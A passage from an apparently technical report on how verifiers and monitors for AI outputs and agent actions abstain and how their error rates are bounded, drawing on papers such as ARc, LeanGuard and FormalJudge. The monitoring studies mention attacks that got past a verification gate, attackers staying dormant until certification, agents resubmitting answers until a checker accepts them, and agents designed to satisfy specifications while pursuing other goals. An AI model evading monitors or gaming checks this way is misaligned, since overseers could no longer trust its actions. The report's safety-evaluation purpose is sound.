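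Kaur makes the same calculation for sets of harmful prompts that developers use to test chatbots. A model that gives a harmful response to 1 prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 prompts. Kaur also calculates that someone who thought harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% equally likely should still give the higher rate a 44% probability after seeing no harmful responses on AdvBench. If the two rates were 1% and 0.5%, the probability of the higher rate would fall to 7%.

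Testers can get around the rarity by collecting unsafe cases on purpose. Suppose a verifier accepts none of 100 such cases, so that its false-accept rate is at most 3.0%, and that it accepts 5% of safe cases. If 1 case in 1,000 is unsafe in actual use, the unsafe share of its accepts is at most

$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.030}{0.001 \times 0.030 + 0.999 \times 0.05} \approx 0.06\%.$$

That bound is a tenth of the one from 500 ordinary accepts, and it takes a fifth as many checks. Abstention still loosens it. If the verifier accepted 90% of safe cases, with the same false-accept rate, the bound would be about 0.003%, because there would be 18 times as many correct accepts for the same number of false ones. The calculation also assumes that the collected cases resemble the unsafe cases that occur in use, which is hard to check when unsafe cases are rare.

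### A gate with no recorded bypasses

In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) tested a verifier mainly on deliberately unsafe cases. The verifier is meant to stop an agent from acting on content it has hallucinated in screenshots, documents or web pages.

Each type of action has a list of conditions. For a click, the button must exist at the stated position, match the user's task and come from a safe source. Separate programs check the conditions against the page's code, the text visible in the image and the accessibility tree (a description of the page for screen readers), and issue a certificate for each condition they can confirm. The agent's statements don't count as evidence. A gate allows the action if every condition has an acceptable certificate. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts a condition or a required source is missing, and prompts the user if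 the evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible.

| Test | Unsafe cases | Unsafe cases allowed | Reported upper bound | Bound from $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on the checking programs | 1,700 | 0 | 0.22% | 0.18% |
| End-to-end tasks (200) | 140 | 0 | 2.67% | 2.1% |
| Browser tasks (120) | 85 | 0 | 4.3% | 3.5% |

The reported bounds come from the Wilson formula, which for zero errors is $z^2/(n+z^2)$ with $z = 1.96$. The formula would give 1.9% for 0 of 200 and 3.1% for 0 of 120. The paper's higher figures match the numbers of unsafe tasks, 140 and 85, which are the right denominators for a false-accept rate. The Wilson figures exceed those in the last column mainly because they are the upper ends of two-sided intervals, which leave 2.5% in the upper tail, while the last column's bounds leave 5%.

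All 60 safe end-to-end tasks ran to completion. In the browser test, the gate allowed 30 of the 35 safe actions and passed the other five to the user. Its zero false accepts therefore did not come from abstaining on nearly everything.

The 1,700 attacks are weaker evidence than 1,700 independent tests would be. They consist of 17 types with 100 attacks each, and each type fooled the program it targeted either every time or never. If attacks of one type always succeed or fail together, there are only 17 independent cases, and the upper bound on the false-accept rate for 0 of 17 is 16%. That bound is probably too pessimistic for the gate as a whole, because attacks of the same type can have different outcomes against it. When the researchers removed a defence, 25 of 100 attacks of one type got through.

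The gate also reached zero false accepts only after repairs. In an earlier round, 15% of 1,500 attacks got past it. Zhang and colleagues then added four defences against the kinds of attack that had worked and retested the gate on largely the same types. The second round is good evidence that the repairs work, but it gives little information about attacks that nobody has tried. In a separate stress test, 428 of 600 attacks that removed or renamed metadata fields succeeded, although an attacker would need control of the underlying infrastructure to mount them. Zhang and colleagues state that they have not established robustness against attackers who adapt to the checking programs.

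### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

The bounds so far are for a verifier that was fixed before the test. Developers usually want to use labelled data to choose the threshold as well. The image classifiers of Geifman and El-Yaniv got their thresholds from an algorithm called selection with guaranteed risk, which chooses a threshold and bounds its error rate on the same data. It needs a trained classifier, a confidence score, a target error rate $r^*$, a permitted probability of failure δ and *m* labelled cases, and works as follows:

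1. Sort the *m* cases by confidence.
2. Set the threshold at the confidence of the middle case. Count the *n* cases at or above it, and the *k* errors among them.
3. Find the bound *b* that solves
$$\sum_{j=0}^{k} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}.$$
4. If *b* is below $r^*$, lower the threshold so that the classifier decides more cases. Otherwise raise it. Either way, move to the middle of the remaining range and repeat from step 2.
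5. After $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

With no errors, the left side in step 3 is $(1-b)^n$, so the bound is the zero-error bound at a stricter confidence level. The level is stricter because each round of the search could produce a bound that is too low, and dividing δ by the number of rounds keeps the total probability of this below δ.

With 5,000 labelled cases, there are 13 rounds. If δ is 5%, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 1% takes at least 554 decisions without an error, compared with 299 for a threshold fixed in advance. A target of 0.1% cannot be met, because even 5,000 decisions without an error would give a bound of 0.11%.

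The guaranteed error rate includes false rejects, so a developer who cares only about false accepts could run the algorithm on acceptances alone and treat everything else as an abstention. The algorithm can miss its target when the confidence score ranks the cases badly, and it still returns a threshold, so the developer also needs to check the bound it returns.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats choosing a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The hypothesis for each candidate threshold is that its error rate exceeds the target, and rejecting the hypothesis certifies the threshold. The method can control several error rates at once, including rates that don't consistently rise or fall with the threshold. It can also test the thresholds in order, starting from the strictest, with each test at the full δ, and stop at the first failure. This search certifies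 a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the sequence passes its test, so δ doesn't need to be divided among the tests.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this search to language models that judge which of two summaries people would prefer. The target was for the judges to agree with people on at least 90% of the comparisons they decided, with a 10% chance of failure allowed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, a cascade of three models met the target 90.8% of the time. A simpler method, using GPT-4-turbo, chose the most lenient threshold with a measured error below 10% on the 500 calibration cases. It met the target only 47.5% of the time. The cascade was far more reliable and still decided nearly as many comparisons, 56% compared with 58% for the simpler method.

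Conformal methods compare the score of a new case with the scores of labelled ones, assuming only that the cases could equally well have come in any order. Gui, Jin and Ren (2024), in *Conformal Alignment*, use them to select trustworthy outputs from a batch. For each new output they compute

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of bad calibration outputs that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of calibration outputs}},$$

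and accept those with the smallest values, up to a cutoff that depends on the whole batch. This is the same ranking argument that gave the $1/(m+1)$ formula in the previous section. The method keeps the expected share of bad outputs among those accepted at or below a chosen level. That is an average over many batches, and a particular batch can be worse. An empty selection counts as having no errors, so a method that always abstained would satisfy the guarantee too.

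Conformal risk control, another conformal method, is harder to apply to accepted cases. Its standard theorem requires a loss that only rises or only falls as the threshold changes. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that accepting one more answer can raise or lower the error rate among accepted answers. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly.

Some guarantees limit false alarms rather than false accepts. CRC Monitor, a system that stops a language model when a safety score falls too low, has a guarantee of this kind. According to *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, it kept to the requested false-alarm rate. It detected 99.5% of harmful outputs in one dataset but only 32% of harmful conversations in another, where its false-accept rate was therefore 68%.

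### What voids a guarantee

The calculation has to account for every choice that developers make by looking at the test results. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a verifier on 2,995 accepts each, and in the long run 0.1% of each version's accepts are unsafe. Each version has a 5% chance of a clean record, meaning no false accepts in its test, so the team has a 64% chance of getting at least one clean record to publish.

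The bound $1 - 0.05^{1/m}$ still holds if developers set the threshold at the highest-scoring unsafe test case, as in the previous section, even though they then use the same cases to set the threshold and to test the verifier. The false-accept rate exceeds *t* only if all *m* test cases score below the level that a share *t* of unsafe cases exceed. This has probability $(1-t)^m$, which is 0.05 when *t* equals the bound. The bound no longer holds if the developers also compare several scoring methods on those cases and keep the best.

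When to stop testing is another such choice. Suppose a team plans to stop after 2,995 accepts if none are false, but to continue to 4,742 if one is. Zero false accepts in 2,995 would justify a bound of 0.1% on its own, as would one in 4,742. But under this plan, a verifier with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has a 7.6% chance of passing, and further extensions would raise it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound on the probability that the next test will reveal a kind of failure not seen before, and this bound stays valid however often a developer checks it.

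Dependence between cases has a similar effect to a smaller sample. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of cases by

$$1 + (s-1)\rho,$$

where *s* is the size of each group of related cases and ρ is the correlation within a group. Even with a correlation of only 0.1, Zhang and colleagues' 1,700 attacks in groups of 100 would be worth about 156 independent ones, for a bound of roughly 1.9%. (Kaur warns that putting the corrected number into the exact formula is only a rough guide.)

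It is sometimes unclear what should count as one case. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports its zero false accepts as 0 of 20 components, with a bound of 13.9%, and as 0 of 54 when it counts the same component under different conditions as separate cases, with a bound of 5.4%. Kaur argues that when a person attacks a verifier and adjusts each attempt based on the last, the whole campaign is a single trial. A hundred failed attempts by one expert would then count as one failure to break the verifier.

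A guarantee can also fail because the cases change. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, set abstention thresholds for language models on one dataset and used them on another, with tasks such as finding names in text and answering factual questions. The target was an average error of at most 10% on the outputs the models released, and 14 of 16 transfers missed it. Without abstaining, the models' error on the new data was between 40% and 84%. Kotte shows that if the error without abstention is μ and the target is α, any method that meets the target must abstain on a share of at least

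$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

For these datasets that means 33% to 82% of inputs, even with a perfect ranking.

Kotte also tried a monitor that keeps updating its evidence and abstains whenever it can't certify the error rate. It stayed within the target on all 16 transfers, but it needs the correct answer for every case, including those it abstained on. Kotte proves that feedback on accepted cases alone can't sustain such a guarantee under arbitrary changes, unless the system accepts nothing. A verifier that defers to people may instead get feedback only on the deferred cases, because reviewers judge those and nobody checks the accepted ones.

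Attackers can cause the change themselves. Singh (2026) proves in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no test can limit what an attacker does after certification if the attacker stays inactive until then and nobody inspects the system afterwards.

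## How often do verifiers that check with formal logic manage to decide?

A logic solver works only on formal statements, and most chatbot output is ordinary language, so a language model usually has to translate the output first. Once it is translated, the solver can prove a verdict that holds wherever the cases come from, which statistical testing can't do, but the verdict may still be wrong if the translation is. Designers therefore make the verifier abstain when a translation looks doubtful, which accounts for many of its abstentions.

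Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a verifier of this kind, Automated Reasoning checks (ARc), which checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy, such as an airline's refund rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, explains how ARc works and reports how often it accepts an answer.

### From a policy document to a finding

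ARc turns the policy into logic once, before it checks any answers. A language model works through the document piece by piece and writes variables (such as whether a visit is in low season) and rules that connect them. ARc merges the pieces into a single policy model, which experts can inspect, test and correct. Each answer then goes through three steps:

1. Three language models separately translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion, using the policy model's variables.
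2. A solver compares the translations by their logical meaning. The confidence in a claim "if *P*, then *C*" is the share of translations that imply it without contradicting *P*. By default, all three must do so.
3. If the claim passes, the solver checks whether *C* follows from *P* and the policy.

An and colleagues illustrate this with a park's admission fees. A senior who wants to visit in low season has $35.40, and the chatbot wrongly answers that this isn't enough. Without park credits, the price is $35.75 after the 40% senior discount, a processing fee and tax. But the visitor can pay partly with credits, which cost 60 cents on the dollar. Using them cuts the discount to 25% but lowers the total to about $35.34.

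ARc returned the finding Satisfiable, which means the policy is compatible with the answer but doesn't imply it. It also returned two scenarios, one in which the visitor gets in and one in which they don't. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the same answer valid.

### Seven findings, three verdicts

| Finding | Meaning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The conclusion follows from the premises and the policy | Accept |
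| Invalid | The conclusion contradicts them | Reject |
| Satisfiable | The conclusion could be true or false | Abstain (borderline) |
| Impossible | The premises contradict the policy | Abstain |
| TranslationAmbiguous | Too few translations agree | Abstain |
| NoTranslations | The models can't express the text in the policy's variables | Abstain |
| TooComplex | The text or its translation is too long | Abstain |

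The verdicts in the last column are not ARc's labels, and two of them are debatable. A Satisfiable result shows that the answer doesn't follow from the policy, which is a reason to reject it as it stands, but it doesn't show whether the answer is true for this user. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* suggests rewriting such an answer, asking the user about the missing condition, or sending the answer with a caveat.

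A result of Impossible may be due to a fault in the policy model rather than a wrong answer. In one test, the chatbot correctly answered that a passenger who had been denied boarding could get a refund. The policy model contained that rule, but also a general rule against refunds for anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. Because the two rules contradicted each other, the verifier returned Impossible for the correct answer.

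TranslationAmbiguous is the clearest case of abstention. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that the verifier returns it rather than give a result that might be incorrect.

When an answer contains several claims, ARc's overall result is the worst finding among them. AWS ranks an ambiguous translation as worse than an invalid claim, so an answer with one of each counts as ambiguous. Longer answers are also less likely to be accepted. If each claim independently had an 80% chance of being found Valid, an answer with three claims would pass only 51% of the time.

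In their main results, An and colleagues merge the other six findings into "not valid", so they report an acceptance rate but no abstention rate or coverage. They count a correct answer that ARc wrongly called Invalid the same as one on which it abstained, even though an abstention isn't an error and only leaves the answer for someone else to check.

### Reaching 99% by accepting little

The main test used 563 question-answer pairs about policy documents, 377 valid and 186 invalid. An and colleagues made most of the invalid pairs by altering correct answers, for example by removing a condition or reversing the claim, and they acknowledge that real chatbot errors may look different. ARc checked each pair three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions, using policy models that nobody had corrected by hand.

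| Verifier | Correct accepts | False accepts | "Soundness" | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 169 | 10 | 99.4% | 94.4% | 14.9% |
| ARc, two of three agree | 191 | 14 | 99.2% | 93.2% | 16.9% |
| ARc, single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% | 92.2% | 28.0% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 99.9% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking | 622 | 49 | 97.1% | 92.7% | 55.0% |

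An and colleagues don't use "soundness" in the logician's sense of no false accepts. They divide the false accepts by all decisions:

$$\text{soundness} = 1 - \frac{\text{false accepts}}{\text{all decisions}} = 1 - (\text{acceptance rate}) \times (1 - \text{precision}).$$

ARc accepted 10.6% of the cases, and 5.6% of those accepts were false. False accepts were therefore 0.6% of all cases, which gives ARc a score of 99.4%. A verifier can raise this score by making fewer mistakes among its accepts or by accepting fewer cases, and one that accepts nothing scores 100%. Since a third of the benchmark cases are faulty, accepting 3% of cases at random would on average meet the 99% target that An and colleagues set. ARc is much better than random, since 10 of its 179 accepts were false and random selection would have produced about 59 false accepts.

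LINC, an older system, translates the policy and the question into logic together and takes a majority vote over the solver's results. It failed to produce a usable translation in 696 of the 1,689 cases, compared with 5 for ARc. Such failures count as "not valid", so they can lower LINC's recall but never its soundness. In an earlier version of the same paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) wrote that existing approaches could not reach 99% soundness. In the later version, LINC has the highest soundness of all the systems but accepts 4.5% of cases.

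Reporting recall next to soundness helps, but it doesn't remove the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which judged the answers without any formal logic, missed the 99% target although its precision was within two points of ARc's. Suppose we kept a random third of its accepts and treated the rest as abstentions. It would then average 99.03% soundness and 18.3% recall. That meets the target with a higher recall than ARc's, even though the model is no better than before at telling valid answers from faulty ones. (To match ARc's own 99.4%, we would have to keep only a fifth of the accepts, and recall would fall to 11.2%, below ARc's.)

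The same calculation casts some doubt on the agreement test. Requiring three matching translations instead of one cut false accepts from 27 to 10 and correct accepts from 317 to 169. Discarding the same number of accepts at random would have left about 14 false ones. With counts this small, the difference between 10 and 14 could be chance, especially because each pair appears three times and the ten false accepts may come from as few as four pairs.

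An and colleagues write that their measure rewards abstention and is incomplete on its own, so they also report recall. They chose it because their customers run chatbots with thousands of conversations a day and want to know how likely any given request is to get a wrong approval, which precision doesn't measure.

ARc's soundness depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If 5% of the chatbot's answers were faulty rather than a third, and ARc still accepted the same share of the faulty ones, its soundness would be 99.9%. A verifier that accepted a fifth of all answers at random would then meet the 99% target.

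AWS's launch announcement, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), doesn't define the accuracy in its title. On the benchmark, ARc's accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.4%, because every valid answer it didn't accept counts as an error.

### Correcting the policy by hand

ARc did better when people corrected the policy model. An and colleagues compared an uncorrected and a corrected model of an airline's refund policy on 62 test items, 44 of them valid. With the uncorrected model, ARc accepted 11 valid items and 2 faulty ones. After several person-hours of corrections, it accepted 20 valid items and no faulty ones, which raised recall from 25% to 45.5%. A stricter agreement threshold could not have both raised recall and removed the false accepts.

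Some of the corrections settled questions that the airline's text leaves open. For example, the policy offers a refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether passengers who took the delayed flight can also claim it.

None of the accepts were false, but there were only 20. The zero-error formula gives a 95% upper bound of 14% on the share of accepts that are false. That bound is optimistic, because only about a third of the test items were held out while people corrected the policy. If a third of the accepts came from the held-out items, only about seven would count, and the bound would be 35%.

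### What the proof does not cover

The solver can prove that one formal statement follows from others, but not that those statements mean the same as the original text. AWS's documentation describes the solver's step as mathematically sound but warns that the translation may contain errors and that a Valid finding covers only the parts the models translated. In its example, a student writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy model has no variable for whether a note is fake, the system may return Valid, probably with the fake note listed as an untranslated premise, which an application that reads only the verdict would miss.

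A wrong translation can lead to the right verdict. Suppose a rule requires a number to be greater than some limit, and the translation requires it to be smaller. Each version has a solution, so the solver returns "satisfiable" for both. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) compared 950 translations by language models with reference translations and found that 260 led to the same verdict as the reference without being logically equivalent to it. A test that only compares verdicts would count all 260 as successes, although the same mistake might produce a false accept on another question.

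Singh and colleagues then measured how often different checks would rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one. The solver's verdict alone did so 50% of the time, the same as chance, because the translations being compared share the same verdict. A vote among five samples reached 86%, and a language model they trained for the task reached 96%. Their reference translations are not always the only correct reading, so some of the 260 may be defensible.

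Another way to check a translation is to test it on examples. *Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) does this with a method called Semantic Self-Verification. A language model translates a logic puzzle into a program and then, for each condition in the puzzle, invents one situation that satisfies the condition and one that breaks it. For example, if the condition is that Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs, a situation where both repair televisions would break it. The solver checks that the program allows the situations that satisfy the conditions and rules out those that break them. If every example passes, the system marks its answer as verified. Otherwise it tries to repair the program or generates a new one, and if no program passes, it gives its best answer marked as unverified.

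The system never rejects, so its acceptance rate equals its coverage. With GPT-4, coverage ranged from 21.7% on law school admission questions to 75.2% on a set of artificial puzzles. Across all five datasets, the system verified 1,013 of 1,834 answers, or 55%. A few verified answers disagreed with the datasets' labels, but Raza and Milic-Frayling found that the labels were wrong, and they confirmed the law school corrections against the original answer key. That leaves no false accepts, which gives an upper bound of 0.3% on the false accept rate among verified answers. For the 50 verified law school answers alone, the bound is 5.8%.

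About 65% of the answers that the system left unverified on the law school questions were also right. In a sample of failed checks, errors in the program caused most of the failures, but in 10% the program was correct and the invented example was wrong.

The results depended heavily on the model's ability. With the older GPT-3.5, the system verified only 6.6% of all answers and none on the law school questions, and 5 of the 121 answers it accepted were wrong. In one, the model had treated "nice" and "kind" as the same property, and no example distinguished them. In another, it had translated "Fiona is quiet" as "Fiona is not quiet" in both the program and the example, so the two agreed. ARc can also accept a wrong answer this way if all three models misread a sentence in the same way.

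*LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) checks students' proofs in a linear algebra course by translating each step into Lean, a programming language for machine-checked mathematics. Of 56 complete and correct proofs, it accepted 41, marked 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Some correct steps failed because a needed theorem was missing from the system's library, others because the student hadn't stated the size of a matrix. LeanSide shows the same kind of error mark whether a step is wrong or the prover couldn't prove it, so its results, like ARc's, mix rejections with abstentions.

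LeanSide translated 22 of the 117 wrong steps unfaithfully, often by correcting them. If a student forgot to transpose a matrix, for example, the formula might not be legal in Lean, and the translator would fix it so that it compiled. Lean could then prove a step that the student had not written. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy only on faithfully translated steps, where they found only one wrong step that passed. LeanSide had classed that step as a repetition of a known fact, and it doesn't check such repetitions. Their count therefore leaves out any wrong steps that passed because the translator had corrected them.

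### Verifiers that always return a verdict

A verifier that uses formal logic need not abstain when a translation is doubtful. *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) presents FormalJudge, a verifier that checks records of what agents have done and always answers yes or no. A language model splits the user's instructions into small factual questions and answers them from the record, and a solver combines the answers. In one example, a user with a budget of $800 wants a hotel in Paris from the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750 but books the hotel from March 15, although the flight lands on March 16. The budget condition holds but the date condition fails, so the verdict is "unsafe".

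With Claude Opus 4.5 as the language model, FormalJudge's accuracy ranged from 64% to 97%, depending on the benchmark and the agent. Zhou and colleagues had no human labels and measured accuracy against the majority vote of three leading models. They trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes splits the instructions wrongly or misreads the record. FormalJudge has no agreement test that would make it abstain in such cases, so these errors affect its verdicts.

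*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of the translation at run time. Its verifier checks an agent's tool calls, such as a request to refund an order. These are already structured data, so only the policy needs translating, and only once. A language model drafted 45 rules for retail, airline and telecom customer service, and people reviewed and corrected them. LeanGuard allows or denies each call, and denies it if any evidence is missing. Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that it allows a call only if the formal policy does.

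In 7,720 decisions, LeanGuard denied 1,613 calls and allowed the other 79%. It let through no calls that the formal policy forbids, whereas agents without the guard made at least 33. The proof guarantees that no forbidden call gets through as long as the evidence is accurate and every call passes through the guard, but it doesn't cover mistakes in formalizing the policy. A language model that compared the agents' actions with the original written policy still flagged 6.5% of the guarded conversations, down from 9.7% without the guard. When Sankar and colleagues audited the flagged conversations, they found some mistakes by the model, but also requirements missing from the formal policy and false records of customers' consent.

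| Verifier and test | How often it accepts or decides | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| ARc, benchmark | Accepts 10.6% of 1,689 cases | 10 of 179 accepts |
| ARc, corrected airline policy | Accepts 32% of 62 cases | 0 of 20 accepts |
| LINC, same benchmark as ARc | Accepts 4.5% of 1,689 cases | 1 of 76 accepts |
| Semantic Self-Verification, GPT-4 | Accepts 55% of 1,834 answers | 0 of 1,013 accepts, after label corrections |
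| Semantic Self-Verification, GPT-3.5 | Accepts 6.6% of 1,834 answers | 5 of 121 accepts |
| LeanSide | Accepts 41 of 56 correct proofs | 1 wrong step among those translated faithfully |
| FormalJudge | Decides every case | 3% to 36% of verdicts |
| LeanGuard, customer service | Allows 79% of 7,720 calls | 0 under its own formal policy |

The tasks differ too much to rank the verifiers, but coverage seems to depend more on the translation into logic than on the solver. Raza and Milic-Frayling saw no failures caused by their solver, while changing the language model cut coverage from 55% to 6.6%. ARc, which has to translate free-form answers into the vocabulary of a policy, accepts far less than LeanGuard, whose inputs need no translation.

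A verifier that decides every case can also prevent agents from completing harmless tasks. In a second benchmark, which tests agents against attacks, Sankar and colleagues gave LeanGuard a policy that let agents read data but not change anything. The success rate of attacks in the user's own instructions fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of those tasks require changes. Success on harmless tasks stayed about the same in telecom, where they rarely require changes.

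### Revising an answer until it passes

An and colleagues argue that ARc's low recall means more deferrals rather than more failures, because a chatbot can revise an answer that ARc doesn't accept or pass the question to a customer support agent. They tested revision by having a language model rewrite answers using ARc's feedback and resubmit them. On human-corrected policies from six businesses, the share of accepted answers rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds. On the benchmark, it rose from 10.5% to 19.2% after three rounds and 23.6% after ten.

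Revision therefore recovers many answers, but someone else must still handle more than half of those on the real policies and three quarters of those on the benchmark. It also works least well on the clearest abstentions. Within five rounds, 83% of answers that began as Invalid and 69% of those that began as Satisfiable became Valid. In the park example, the chatbot could fix its answer by adding "unless you use credits". Only 40% of the NoTranslations cases and 25% of the TranslationAmbiguous ones became Valid, and none of the Impossible ones did. When the translation failed, An and colleagues found it more effective to revise the policy model, which is work for the people who maintain it.

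These figures count answers that ARc accepted, not answers that people found correct. Each new attempt also gives ARc another chance to accept a faulty answer. In the main test, it accepted 1.8% of the faulty answers. At that rate, a chatbot that submitted ten faulty answers would get at least one accepted about 17% of the time if the attempts were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because attempts at the same question are unlikely to be fully independent.

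The best direct evidence comes from 14 benchmark questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable. After up to ten revisions, ARc had accepted an answer to one of them, a group of three language-model judges had accepted answers to nine, and three other methods had accepted answers to all 14. ARc thus accepted far fewer answers after repeated attempts than the alternatives did, though 14 questions are too few for a precise rate.

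FormalJudge's feedback had a larger effect. Zhou and colleagues gave agents the formal specification and the conditions they had violated, then let them try again. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 70.7% to 99.8% on their safety measure in three rounds, while the much smaller Qwen-7B went from 30.8% to 49.4%. Such detailed feedback also shows an agent what the verifier checks. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that someone could design agents to satisfy a specification while pursuing other goals.

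Most actions that LeanGuard denied stayed denied. Agents later met the missing requirement and completed 5.5% of denied actions when LeanGuard gave no reason, and 9.1% when it named the broken rule and added a hint. Many of the denials were correct, so a higher completion rate wouldn't necessarily be better.

Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a small change that would make a denied call acceptable, such as sending a refund to the original payment method. The search found a provably acceptable change for 88 of the 252 denials that came from a wrong value in the call, typically in about two milliseconds. They ran it only on recorded conversations, so the agents never received the suggestions. The proof shows that the policy permits the changed call, but not that the customer would want it.

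The students who used LeanSide made progress in roughly three out of five revisions. In most of the others they got stuck, often because Lean's error messages concerned details they had thought too obvious to write down. When they suspected the verifier was wrong, some added detail to help it and others resubmitted the same proof. One student resubmitted an unchanged partial proof and got a useful hint instead of a confusing error message, because the prover, a language model, succeeded on the second run.

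## How much do learned monitors gain by abstaining?

Verifiers that use formal logic often abstain because a translation or a proof attempt has failed. A learned monitor rarely has such a clear trigger for abstaining, because it can produce a verdict for almost any input. To abstain in the right places, it needs a signal that its verdict on a particular case may be wrong, and the gain from abstaining depends on how well that signal predicts errors.

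### Turning doubt into an abstention

Learned monitors most commonly abstain when a confidence score falls below a threshold, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's image classifiers do. Others abstain when several models disagree about the same case, much as ARc compares its three translations. A language model can also be allowed to answer "uncertain". There is then no threshold to set, and how often it abstains depends on the model's tendencies and the wording of the prompt.

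A monitor that abstains at random is a fair baseline for all three. It withholds right and wrong verdicts in the same proportion as it makes them, so its error rate on the remaining cases doesn't change. With a useful signal, a monitor withholds mostly wrong verdicts. A signal's ability to separate right verdicts from wrong ones is usually measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right verdict scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a signal no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

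### Four models reading the same drawing

In *VERDICT*, Guan, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared several signals on a task unrelated to safety but with clear right answers. Chemistry papers show molecules as drawings, and the team's system uses four different models, called recognizers, to convert each drawing into a machine-readable structure. It keeps the readings it rates as reliable and abstains on the rest. The team works for SES AI, a company that uses the system in its own chemistry platform. They tested it on 263 journal drawings with known structures.

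One signal came from redrawing the molecule from the model's reading and comparing the result with the original pixel by pixel. Its AUROC was 0.547, statistically indistinguishable from chance. Two correct drawings of a molecule can differ in font, spacing and layout, and the comparison mostly measured those differences. Even with a threshold tuned using the correct answers, abstaining on this signal reduced the share of drawings with an accepted, correct reading from 74.5% to 20.5%.

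One recognizer's own confidence did somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.666. Guan and colleagues also had three of the recognizers read redrawn versions of their own answers to see whether they got the same molecule again. One recognizer got the same molecule for 92% of the drawings, but its consistency barely predicted whether its answers were correct (AUROC 0.566), since a model can repeat a mistake as easily as a correct answer. The number of recognizers that agreed on the molecule was by far the best signal, with an AUROC of 0.916.

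The table shows the results as the system requires more of them to agree. The last two columns count the readings lost under each stricter rule compared with the row above.

| Recognizers that must agree | Accepted | Wrong among accepted | Wrong readings given up | Right readings given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (accept everything) | 263 (100%) | 67 (25.5%) | – | – |
| 2 | 215 (81.7%) | 24 (11.2%) | 43 | 5 |
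| 3 | 137 (52.1%) | 2 (1.5%) | 22 | 56 |
| 4 | 59 (22.4%) | 1 (1.7%) | 1 | 77 |

Requiring two recognizers to agree is clearly worthwhile, because nearly every reading it discards is wrong. Requiring three discards about two and a half right readings for each wrong one, which is worthwhile if a wrong structure does more harm than a few missing ones. Requiring all four discards 77 right readings to remove one wrong one, and the error rate doesn't fall.

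Requiring unanimity also weakens the evidence for precision, because it leaves few accepted readings to check. Guan and colleagues used the Learn then Test method to calculate lower bounds on precision, and the bound drops from 94.0% with three recognizers to 89.3% with four. They recommend relying on these bounds rather than on the observed precision, because they chose the thresholds on the same 263 drawings they used to measure it.

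Requiring unanimity did help on patent drawings. In one set, the error rate fell from 4.2% to 2.1%, while coverage fell from 85% to 53%. In another, the error rate fell from 1.1% to zero, and coverage from 76% to 43%. That zero is based on about 213 accepted drawings, so the true error rate could be as high as 1.4%, which is no better than the 1.1% observed under the looser rule.

When a fifth recognizer was added and four of the five had to agree, the system accepted 42% of the journal drawings with 99.1% precision. Requiring unanimity among the original four had led it to accept only 23%, with 98.3% precision. The information from the fifth recognizer let the system decide more cases without losing precision, which a stricter threshold on the original four could not do.

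Agreement between models is weak evidence that a label is right when the models make the same mistakes. Guan and colleagues ran the system on images cropped from published papers and found that a looser rule for matching readings produced 2,193 extra labels, none of which was a complete molecule. The recognizers had agreed on fragments and placeholders, and the developers had to write a separate filter to exclude them. The final system labelled about 21% of 29,764 crops, but many of the crops didn't show a usable molecule. A chemist checked 400 of the labels. Excluding a few the chemist couldn't judge, 99.5% of labels with at least three recognizers in agreement were right, as were 95.8% of those with two.

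Nearly all the benefit came from abstaining. When the system had to answer for every drawing, a vote of the four recognizers was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 70.7% for the best recognizer alone.

### Models that seldom say "uncertain"

Citation checkers look for references that a language model has made up or garbled. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested them on 1,119 references, of which 54% were faulty. Its "false positives" are genuine references that the checker flags, which are false rejects in this report's terms. A faulty reference that passes as genuine is a false accept.

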